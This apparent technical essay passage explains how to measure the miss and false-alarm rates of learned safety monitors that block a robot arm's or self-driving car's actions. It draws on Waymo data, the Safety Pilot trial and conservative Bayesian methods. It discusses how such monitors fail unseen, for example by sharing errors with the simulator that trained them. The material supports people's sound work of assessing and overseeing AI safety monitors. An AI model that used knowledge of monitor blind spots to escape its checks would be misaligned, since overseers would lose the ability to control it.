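| Shadow mode | Scores, decisions, actions and results | All four, unless a person or another safeguard steps in | Whoever the unfiltered arm already puts at risk |
| Warnings to a person | The same, plus each warning and the person's reaction | Correct passes and misses, plus the results of ignored warnings | The same people, plus anyone harmed by a distracted or needless reaction |
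| Restricted authority | The same, plus each rejected action and its replacement | Correct passes and misses | People and goods in the restricted area, now also from wrong stops |
| Wider authority | The same, over more conditions | Correct passes and misses | Everyone near the arm, including people who may not know about the critic |

In shadow mode, the critic runs on live data and logs its decisions, but they don't affect the arm. The arm carries out even the actions the critic would have rejected, so the team sees the results. Only the first rejection in each episode is representative, because blocking that action would have changed everything after it. Shadow mode also can't test the fallback, such as whether the arm can safely put down a parcel halfway through a lift.

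Once the critic issues warnings, an operator may react and change the outcome. A critic with restricted authority might control only lifts of light parcels to the lowest shelf, at half speed. Expanding its authority adds heavier parcels and work near people. Operators may then watch the robot arm less closely, so the critic's misses, which they used to catch, can become failures.

### Why a safe stop proves little

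If the critic stops a lift and the parcel stays intact, nobody knows whether the arm would have dropped it. Suppose the critic has a false-alarm rate of 8% and catches every hazard. In 10,000 episodes, only one of which contains a hazard, it will stop the arm about 801 times. All of these stopped episodes may end safely, but only one stop prevented a failure. A critic that stopped 8% of episodes at random would produce almost the same record of safe stops.

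The team therefore needs a way to decide afterwards which stops were necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes one for a monitor that allows or blocks the actions a self-driving car proposes.

1. Before looking at the results, fix a rule for the right decision that does not use the monitor's own score. Intervening is right only if continuing with the proposed action would break a stated safety condition.
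2. If no intervention has changed the part of the future that the rule depends on, take the label from what actually happened. This is a factual label.
3. Otherwise, use the data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened. This gives a counterfactual label.

The rule for judging the critic's decisions has to be independent of the critic's score, because a critic that supplies its own ground truth will always look accurate. In *LabGuard* (2026), which turns written laboratory rules into monitors for simulated robots, most violation counts come from the safety layer's own log. Only one experiment, on pouring, uses an independent check of the outcome.

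### A log of six decisions

Salako and Muhammad illustrate the scheme with an invented log of a car approaching another object. The team is assessing the monitor at speeds of 10–15 m/s, so row 418 belongs to a different set of conditions.

| Row | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Monitor | Right decision | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 14.9 | 24.6 | 7.4 | Allow | Allow | Factual | Correct pass |
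| 418 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 7.6 | Intervene | Intervene | Counterfactual | Correct stop |
| 419 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 7.5 | Intervene | Intervene | Counterfactual | Correct stop |
| 420 | 14.8 | 22.4 | 7.3 | Intervene | Allow | Counterfactual | False alarm |
| 421 | 14.6 | 21.6 | 7.1 | Allow | Allow | Factual | Correct pass |
| 422 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 7.3 | Allow | Intervene | Factual | Miss |

The labels are factual for the three passes and counterfactual for the three stops. In row 420, the monitor stopped the car, but the reconstruction showed that the car could have continued safely. In row 422, the monitor let the car continue, and the safety condition was then broken.

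The example also shows why the rule needs a time limit. The distance shrinks by 0.7 or 0.8 m per row, so the rows are about a tenth of a second apart, and a collision would be about three seconds away. If the safety condition were "no collision", row 417 could not have a factual label, because the interventions in the next three rows would have changed the outcome. The labels make sense only if the condition can be checked almost immediately, such as a minimum distance. For the arm, it would be simpler to label each lift once, by whether the planned lift would have dropped the parcel without an interruption.

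Salako and Muhammad warn that reconstructions depend on a model, and their confidence calculations do not allow for wrong labels. When failures are rare, even a few wrong labels can distort the measured miss rate. In 100,000 episodes, the arm should meet about 10 hazards, and the critic should raise about 8,000 false alarms. Suppose the critic misses one hazard and stops the other nine, so its miss rate is 10%. If the reconstruction wrongly labels 1% of the false alarms as necessary stops, 80 false alarms are counted as correct along with the nine real ones, and the miss rate appears to be 1 in 90, or 1.1%.

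### Warnings in the Safety Pilot

The Safety Pilot field trial shows what a team can learn at the warning stage. For a year from August 2012, about 2,800 vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan, exchanged their positions and speeds by radio. *Independent Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications* (Nodine, Stevens and colleagues, 2015) covers 127 people who each drove a car with built-in warnings for about six months. The cars recorded data ten times a second and video from six views. Analysts watched the video from 10 seconds before each urgent alert to 5 seconds after it, and judged whether the other vehicle was where it had to be for the alert to be valid.

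Only 33% of 1,115 forward-collision alerts were for a vehicle in the driver's path. The share was 41% for moving vehicles but 10% for stopped ones, probably because alerts for stopped vehicles came at a greater distance, where the other vehicle's lane was less certain.

Even an alert about a vehicle in the driver's path may have been unnecessary. Drivers braked or steered within five seconds of 33% to 79% of these alerts, depending on the manufacturer. No car with forward-collision warnings had a rear-end crash, so drivers who did not react avoided one anyway. When drivers did react, the video could not show whether they would have crashed otherwise.

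Misses were harder to find. The evaluators did not know the manufacturers' warning rules, so they looked for situations similar to those that had triggered alerts. Nodine and colleagues describe this search as exploratory. They found no missed forward-collision alerts, one missed lane-change alert and 11 possible misses at junctions, all involving cars about to pull away from a stop. Because the search relied on the system's own alerts, it could not find kinds of hazard that never triggered one.

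A software update during the trial also changed what this search could find. It cut false junction alerts from 61% to 6% of the total, but alerts at real junctions also fell, from 349 to 119. The greatest distance at which a stopped driver could receive an alert about another vehicle fell from more than 140 m to under 45 m. The evaluators compared possible misses with alerts from the same half of the trial, so a dangerous vehicle 100 m away could count as a miss before the update but not after it. Possible misses fell from eight to three, but this does not show that the new software missed fewer hazards.

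### Replaying drives with and without a monitor

In a simulator, a team can run the same drive with and without the monitor and compare the results. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how such tests reveal both prevented failures and unnecessary interventions.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested five successive versions of a learned driving controller, each in 2,400 simulated scenarios. They first recorded every drive without a monitor, until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same actions with a monitor that detected obstacles from laser measurements. The monitor could raise alerts throughout but could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash.

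This delay kept an early false alarm from slowing the car so much that it never reached the hazard. But it meant that an alert three seconds before a crash counted as a false alarm, even if it was a useful early warning. The design also left out crashes that the monitor might cause, such as a rear-end collision after the car brakes suddenly.

The monitor became less effective as the controller improved, because further training mostly removed the kinds of crash that the monitor was good at preventing. In the lightest traffic, the second version of the controller crashed 0.50 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the fifth crashed 0.29 times. But the monitor prevented 76% of the second version's crashes and only 57% of the fifth's. With the monitor on, the fifth version therefore crashed slightly more often than the second, at 0.125 times per kilometre compared with 0.120.

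*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes measures that separate these effects. Safety gain is the hazard that a monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost. Measured in crashes per kilometre, the monitor's safety gain fell from 0.38 to about 0.17 between the two versions, while residual hazard rose from 0.120 to 0.125. Guerin and colleagues stress that such results apply only to the model and conditions tested.

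The controllers in Terrosi and colleagues' study were far more dangerous than any real car, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the study does show that a team can't assume its critic's miss rate will stay the same when the policy changes. Using the monitor's success rate with the second controller to estimate the fifth controller's crash rate would have given a figure 39% too low, averaged over all traffic levels.

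### Waymo's reconstructed collisions

A real drive can't be replayed exactly, so a model has to estimate what would have happened without an intervention. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) did this for cases where human operators took over from Waymo's self-driving cars. The data cover 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with an operator on board, and 65,000 miles driven without one in 2019 and 2020.

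After each takeover, Waymo ran the driving software in simulation from the car's last position and speed, using the recorded sensor data. It checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with another road user's recorded path. If so, Waymo replaced that road user's recorded movements with a model of human collision avoidance, since a real driver might have braked or swerved. Waymo used the software version that was driving at the time, because engineers had already used these takeovers to improve later versions.

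The cars had 20 actual contacts, and the simulations added 27. Two of the actual contacts would have been worse without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues count them as simulated, giving 18 actual and 29 simulated events. None of the 47 events was likely to cause severe injury, but five of the eight most serious were simulated.

More than 99.9% of takeovers would not have led to contact, which implies at least 27,000 takeovers. If the simulation had wrongly shown no contact for one takeover in 1,000, it would have missed about as many contacts as it found.

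The simulations can produce collisions that would not have happened and miss ones that would have. In one simulated head-on collision, a vehicle travelling the wrong way hit Waymo's stopped car at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was impaired or very tired and would not have reacted. In other cases, a simulated driver may have avoided a crash that a distracted person would have had. The procedure also models other people's reactions only when the first simulation finds an overlap, so it can miss a collision caused by someone's reaction to the car's different path. Schwall and colleagues call the results informative but not definitive, and suggest simulating a range of human responses rather than one.

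### Waymo's learned Critic

Waymo now also uses a learned model, the Critic, to judge driving. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, says the Critic searches driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in a simulator, where the Critic verifies the fixes. A separate safety process decides whether to release the new version.

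The Critic judges logged or simulated driving and does not stop the car as a safety filter would. A separate onboard layer checks each planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes this layer as a backstop for paths that break a limit or risk a collision. According to the post, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework" without the Critic, which reviews millions of road miles and tens of billions of simulated miles a week.

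Neither account gives a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for the Critic, or explains how Waymo compares the Critic's judgments with real outcomes. The December account reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. That is strong evidence about the cars' safety, but it doesn't measure how much poor driving the Critic misses.

The Critic, the simulator and the driving model all derive from one large model, according to the December account. If that model represents a situation wrongly, all three could make the same mistake. Real driving provides some protection, because crashes are visible regardless of the Critic's output, and Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities.

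### Letting some rejected actions go ahead

A more direct way to learn which stops were necessary is to ignore a few of them at random. Suppose the critic can block lifts of padded test boxes and rejects 400 of them. The team lets 40 of those lifts, chosen at random, go ahead and records the results. If none fails, the team can be 95% confident that at most 7.2% of such stops were necessary.

The team has to choose randomly which stops to override. If operators choose, they will probably pick the ones that look harmless, and the critic will seem too cautious. The team can override alarming stops less often, as long as it records each one's chance of being overridden. An overridden stop that had a 20% chance then counts as five stops, and one that had a 2% chance counts as 50.

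This method is good at exposing false alarms, but confirming a correct stop requires letting a real failure happen. If the critic caught every hazard and the team ignored one stop in ten during normal work, they would observe about one failure per 100,000 episodes. Collecting 30 failures would take about 3 million episodes, and the team would have chosen to allow all 30.

Letting a stopped action go ahead may be acceptable for a padded box with a tray to catch it, but not when a person is in the arm's path. The most dangerous actions must therefore have no chance of going ahead once stopped, so their outcomes are never observed. Weighting can't make up for that missing data, and results from padded boxes may not apply to heavy parcels.

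Shadow mode raises the same ethical problem, since none of the critic's stops take effect. At first this adds no risk, because the arm was already working without a filter. But shadow mode becomes harder to justify as evidence grows that the critic's warnings are right.

### Judging the critic with the simulator that trained it

If the team reconstructs outcomes in the simulator that trained the critic, the results may match the critic's decisions because both contain the same errors. Suppose the braking simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.4, while the real value is 0.6. At 10 m/s, the critic will trigger full braking 12.7 m from the obstacle, although the vehicle could travel another 4 m and still stop in time. If the vehicle would have braked within those 4 m, a replay without the intervention will still end in a simulated crash, so the unnecessary stop will appear correct.

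The opposite error can hide misses. Suppose the simulator uses 0.8, as in the earlier example, and a cautious safety driver takes over at 9 m, before the critic flags a danger. The simulation would then show the vehicle continuing to 7 m and stopping safely, although on the real road it would have crashed.

More realistic images do not solve this problem. In February 2026, Waymo announced a generative simulator that can alter a recorded drive to show the car following a different route. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, which may help it depict situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered. However, a convincing video of a car stopping is not evidence that the brakes would have stopped the real car.

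Changing the test conditions helps to some extent. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a driving controller that appeared highly reliable in its training conditions. When the researchers varied conditions according to the physical causes of failure, the car completed the manoeuvre and could be recovered afterwards in only 16.9% of 1,152 trials. These trials were also simulated, so they could reveal weaknesses in the controller but not errors in the simulator's physics.

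The warehouse team can check the reconstructions by running them on cases with known outcomes, such as its 30 real failures. It can also run them on lifts that the critic rejected but the team allowed to go ahead, this time testing them on the current arm.

The team can also repeat each reconstruction with every plausible friction value, and leave the label undecided if the outcome changes. Suppose that in the 100,000-episode example, nine stops are necessary at every value and another 80 are necessary only at some values. With one observed miss, the critic's miss rate could be anything from 1.1% (1 in 90) to 10% (1 in 10), and the team should report the whole range.

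## How much confidence operation without failure gives

If the warehouse arm runs for months with its filter on and never drops a parcel, that is direct evidence about the arm's failure rate, the share of episodes that end in failure. It is much weaker evidence about the critic's miss rate, because the critic can miss a hazard only in an episode that contains one.

### The arm's failure rate and the critic's miss rate

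For n independent episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same formula as for held-out failures. For the arm's 5,000 logged episodes, the bound is about 0.06%. The arm ran those episodes without a filter, so to get the same bound for the filtered arm, the team would need to run another 5,000 episodes with the filter on and see no failures.

Even 5,000 clean episodes with the filter on would provide almost no evidence about the critic. If hazards occur in one of every 10,000 episodes on average, an arm whose critic missed every hazard would still have a 61% chance of completing all 5,000 without failure. With a perfect critic and fallback, the chance would be 100%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

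To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, the critic has to catch 59 hazards without a miss. If one episode in 10,000 contains a hazard, this takes about 590,000 episodes, and a 1% bound takes about 3 million. The failure record can't confirm that assumed hazard rate, because it reflects only the hazard rate multiplied by the miss rate. With one hazard in 10,000 episodes and a 5% miss rate, the arm fails five times in a million episodes. It fails equally often with one hazard in 100,000 episodes and a 50% miss rate. The record will also improve if the warehouse starts to receive sturdier parcels, even with the same critic.

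*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same arithmetic to road deaths. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

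In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, Derek Jones objected to the choice of 100 cars because 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation, not whether cars already on the road have proved safe. By August 2026, Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, but it had to deploy its cars first. Similarly, 100 arms would collect 590,000 episodes 100 times as fast as one, but the team would have to install all 100 before knowing the critic's miss rate.

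### Conservative Bayesian inference

Teams usually have some reason to think a system is safe before they put it into service, but the calculations above ignore it. Bayesian inference includes it as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, which the test results then update. However, a team can rarely justify a whole distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, requires only one or two statements about the distribution. It then uses the prior that gives the lowest confidence while remaining consistent with those statements.

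Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from the belief that, with probability a, the system's failure probability per demand is at most ε. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to work. The team wants to claim that the failure probability is at most some larger value b. After n independent demands without a failure, its confidence in that claim is at least

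a(1 − ε)^n / [ a(1 − ε)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n ]

The worst prior puts all of the probability a at exactly ε, where a good system is least likely to operate without failure, and the rest just above b, where a system that violates the claim is most likely to do so.

Suppose the team is 90% confident that the arm fails in at most one episode in 10,000, and wants to claim at most one in 1,000. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, its confidence in the claim is at least 95.7%. Without a prior, it would need 2,995 such episodes to reach 95%. The 95.7% is a Bayesian probability that the claim is true, while the 95% means that an arm failing more often than once in 1,000 episodes would have had at most a 5% chance of completing all 2,995 without a failure.

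Most of the 95.7% comes from the prior. The 1,000 clean episodes are 2.5 times as likely at a failure rate of ε as at b, so they raise the odds in favour of the claim from 9 to 1 to about 22 to 1. If the team's prior confidence were 50%, the same episodes would raise it to only 71%, and the team would need 3,270 episodes to reach 95%, more than it would need without a prior. If its prior confidence were 95%, it would meet the target without running any episodes.

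The road figures vary just as much. Zhao, Salako and colleagues find that an assessor who is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million. No amount of driving without a death supports a bound below ε, because the assessor's prior belief allows the failure probability to be exactly ε.

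Each hazard is a demand on the critic. The table is for a team that has some prior confidence that the critic misses at most 1% of hazards and wants to claim that it misses at most 5%.

| Prior confidence | Confidence after 30 hazards without a miss | Hazards needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 125 |
| 50% | 78% | 72 |
| 90% | 97% | 19 |
| 95% | 98% | 0 |

The 30 held-out failures can therefore be more than enough evidence or far too little, depending on a number the team has to supply.

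### What could justify the prior

Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the prior on how often systems that passed similar checks later turned out to meet their goal. They also expect much of the confidence in a self-driving car to come from relatively simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

Neither source offers much support for a learned critic. Engineers cannot verify the critic that way, and the *I-FailSense* detector missed 17% of real failures, while the FailureGen detector missed 8%. Results like these do not justify 90% confidence in a miss rate of 1%, and neither does a low miss rate in a simulator whose friction may be wrong.

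The team also has to avoid counting evidence twice. If the team is 90% confident because the critic caught all 30 held-out failures, it can't enter those failures into the formula again.

The chance that the prior belief is wrong also accounts for most of the risk in early operation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a claim that the failure probability is at most q_L, which is true with probability p_L. If the claim is false, the failure probability may be as high as q_H. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

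p_L · q_L + (1 − p_L) · q_H

With 99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most one in a billion, and a worst case of one in 1,000, the chance of failure could be as high as about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Suppose the warehouse team is 90% confident that its critic misses at most 1% of hazards, but has no idea how many it misses if that claim is wrong. The chance that the critic misses the next hazard could be as high as 10.9%. Tightening the claim to 0.1% with the same confidence would only reduce this to 10.1%, so the team would gain more by becoming more confident in the original claim.

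### Confidence bootstrapping

If only operation can show that a system is safe, a team can start with a small amount of operation and expand as the failure-free record grows. To determine how fast the team can expand, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much longer the system can run before the chance of any failure exceeds an accepted level. They call this length of operation the confidence horizon. The team can then limit each stage to the length that the record from earlier stages supports.

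In the simplest version, the team believes with probability P that the system has no design fault that could ever cause a failure. After n clean demands, the chance of another kn without a failure is at least the lowest value, over all x from 0 to 1, of

[ P + (1 − P)x^(k+1) ] / [ P + (1 − P)x ]

Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first n demands. Since n enters only through x, the horizon is always a fixed multiple of past operation. The table shows how long the next stage could be for an arm that has completed 5,000 episodes without failure, if the team wants 95% confidence of no failures in that stage.

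| Prior confidence that the arm has no fault | Horizon as a multiple of past operation | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 1,000 episodes |
| 82% | 1 | 5,000 episodes |
| 92% | 5 | 25,000 episodes |

A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. With a multiple of five, a fleet of constant size can run for five more years after one year without failure. If the operator adds vehicles at a steady rate from the start, the horizon after one year is 1.45 years. In one example, quadrupling the rate of production after five years cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 4.5.

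A single failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early in operation, when a failure would be a strong warning. They also show that the same calculation works approximately for systems that cannot be perfect, if the remaining failure probability adds little risk over the horizon.

The arm could meet this condition only with a very good critic. If the critic misses 1% of hazards and the fallback always works, the arm fails about once in a million episodes. A stage of 25,000 episodes has a 2.5% chance of a failure, which is half of the accepted 5%. If the critic misses 10% of hazards, the chance rises to 22%.

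### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, start from the same problem but do not calculate a horizon. They suggest that a company may deploy a car when the evidence makes it reasonable to expect acceptable safety, even if the uncertainty is large. In return, the company has to test as much as is feasible, follow sound engineering practice, monitor near misses and other warning signs in operation, and have a safety culture strong enough that people act on them.

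A company could collect 100 million miles of road data for its simulations, drive another 10 million miles as a test, and still miss a dangerous situation. If the situation arises once in 100 million miles on average, there is a 37% chance that the road data do not contain it and a 90% chance that the test does not. Many different situations may each be that rare, in which case a large fleet will often encounter one of them.

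Koopman has since argued against bootstrapping by mileage. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), he said relying on a clean record to justify further testing exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the argument includes a belief that the system is probably perfect. He made the same objection to releasing updates in phases. His slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), describe "safety testing" without a driver as unsafe. He would instead base each expansion on the safety case, the structured argument for why the system is safe.

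This objection still applies if the estimate is correct, because a 5% chance of an accident may be too much to impose on people who never agreed to it. The estimate is also only as reliable as the prior. Bootstrapping at least requires the team to state both, so others can challenge them.

Positive trust balance sets no numerical limit on how uncertain a company may be when it deploys, and outsiders can't easily judge a company's safety culture. It also relies on failures giving some warning, and a wet box may burst without any. Repairs are another weakness. Bishop and colleagues warn that trying to fix a machine-learning system may make its failure rate go up and down without steadily reducing it.

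### Averages over different conditions

Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, criticises both Kalra and Paddock's method and conservative Bayesian inference for using one accident rate for all driving conditions. In his example, five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident. They drive 25% of those miles in the most dangerous of five conditions, compared with 10% under the prior. The accident-free miles lower the estimated accident rate in every condition, but with his priors the overall expected rate rises from 0.229% to 0.245% per mile because the mix of conditions is worse than expected.

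*CUBICS* (2026) therefore estimates a separate failure probability for each situation. This shows how little evidence a clean record may give about rare situations. If only 50 of the arm's 5,000 episodes involved wet boxes, the upper bound on the failure rate for wet boxes is 5.8%, about 100 times the overall bound.

A long record without failures can also mislead if outcomes are correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who thinks that failures may come in clusters. As the failure-free record grows, the assessor's worst-case confidence first rises and then falls, because it becomes more plausible that the system is unreliable but has been operating in a long spell of easy conditions. If the system might be free of faults, confidence levels off instead of falling, but this exception is very unlikely to apply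 to a learned critic.

### Logs that do not separate misses from false alarms

Salako and Muhammad compare two kinds of log for a safety monitor. One records only whether each decision was right or wrong, and the other also records whether each error was a miss or a false alarm. Their assessor is 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions. After a long run of correct decisions, the assessor has also reached 95% confidence in a looser bound, and the monitor then makes one error.

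The table shows roughly how many more correct decisions the monitor needs before confidence returns to 95%, if the first run contained about 900 billion.

| Log | Belief about each type of error | Correct decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Types not recorded | Either version | 10 billion |
| Types recorded | Each has a probability of at least 10^−15 | 10 trillion |
| Types recorded | No minimum for each type | No number is enough |

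Without a minimum for each type of error, the assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that never misses a hazard and makes only false alarms. Under that prior, a single miss proves that the monitor is not a good one, and no later success can restore confidence. If the log shows only "an error", the miss could be one of a good monitor's rare false alarms, so confidence can recover.

Even a calculation that uses the worst prior for its data can give too much confidence, because a more detailed log may have a different worst prior. When the log doesn't show which errors were misses and which were false alarms, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible split and using the lowest confidence. If there were no errors, logs with and without error types give the same confidence.

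The complete loss of confidence comes partly from worst-case reasoning. Popov similarly criticizes conservative Bayesian inference, which in his example becomes too pessimistic to be useful after two accidents in 500 miles. An assessor can avoid the complete loss by justifying a minimum probability for each type of error. Such a minimum seems reasonable for a learned critic, but regaining confidence may still take an impractical number of decisions.

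For the arm, counting misses and false alarms together would hide the misses almost completely, because a critic with an 8% false-alarm rate raises about 800 false alarms for every hazard.

### Reusing evidence after a change

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. When either changes, a team may have good reason to think the new situation is no worse, but it can rarely be certain.

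*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated through autumn and winter and will next operate in spring and summer. Adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car's failure probability will be no higher than before. The assessor is also 80% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0001 in each period, and wants to claim that it is at most 0.001 in summer.

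With 200 clean summer scenarios, the reported confidence is 84.4% without winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Those winter scenarios are estimated to replace about 120 summer ones.

The two confidence figures appear too high. Without winter evidence, the formula for a single setting should apply, which gives 82.7%. With winter evidence, the worst case under the stated beliefs includes a 10% chance that the car never fails in winter but just exceeds the limit in summer. Confidence is then 84.7%, and the winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones. The practical conclusion is much the same, since an old scenario is still worth only a fraction of a new one.

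Even a small doubt about whether a software change has made a system less safe can add millions of miles to the driving it needs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider a new version whose predecessor drove 69 million miles without a death, enough to support their 95% claim. The new version needs no further miles if the team is certain that it is no worse, about 19 million if the team is 99% confident, and about 170 million if the team is 80% confident. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the calculation no longer includes a direct 90% belief that the version in use meets its goal. If a team with 80% confidence could justify that belief for the new version, it would need fewer miles by starting again without the old version's record.

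Retraining makes such beliefs harder to justify. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant updates, which can include further training or a new decision threshold. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work.

If the warehouse team retrains the policy, the arm will reach different states and meet different hazards. Clean episodes from before the retraining no longer bound its failure rate, and the hazards the critic caught then may not represent the new ones. For example, Terrosi and colleagues' monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes after the controller had trained further.

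If the team retrains only the critic, it can recover some of the evidence by running the new version on the 30 held-out failures and the stored logs, as long as none of them influenced the retraining. It can't recover the filtered arm's record this way, because the new critic would have stopped the arm at different moments.

Making the threshold stricter is the safest change, because the critic still catches every recorded hazard it caught before. But each additional stop can lead the arm into unfamiliar states, so the team has to measure the filtered arm's failure rate again.

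Frequent updates may leave little time to collect evidence about any one version. If the team retrains the critic every 50,000 episodes, each version will be tested on about five hazards. Even if a version catches all five, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 45%.
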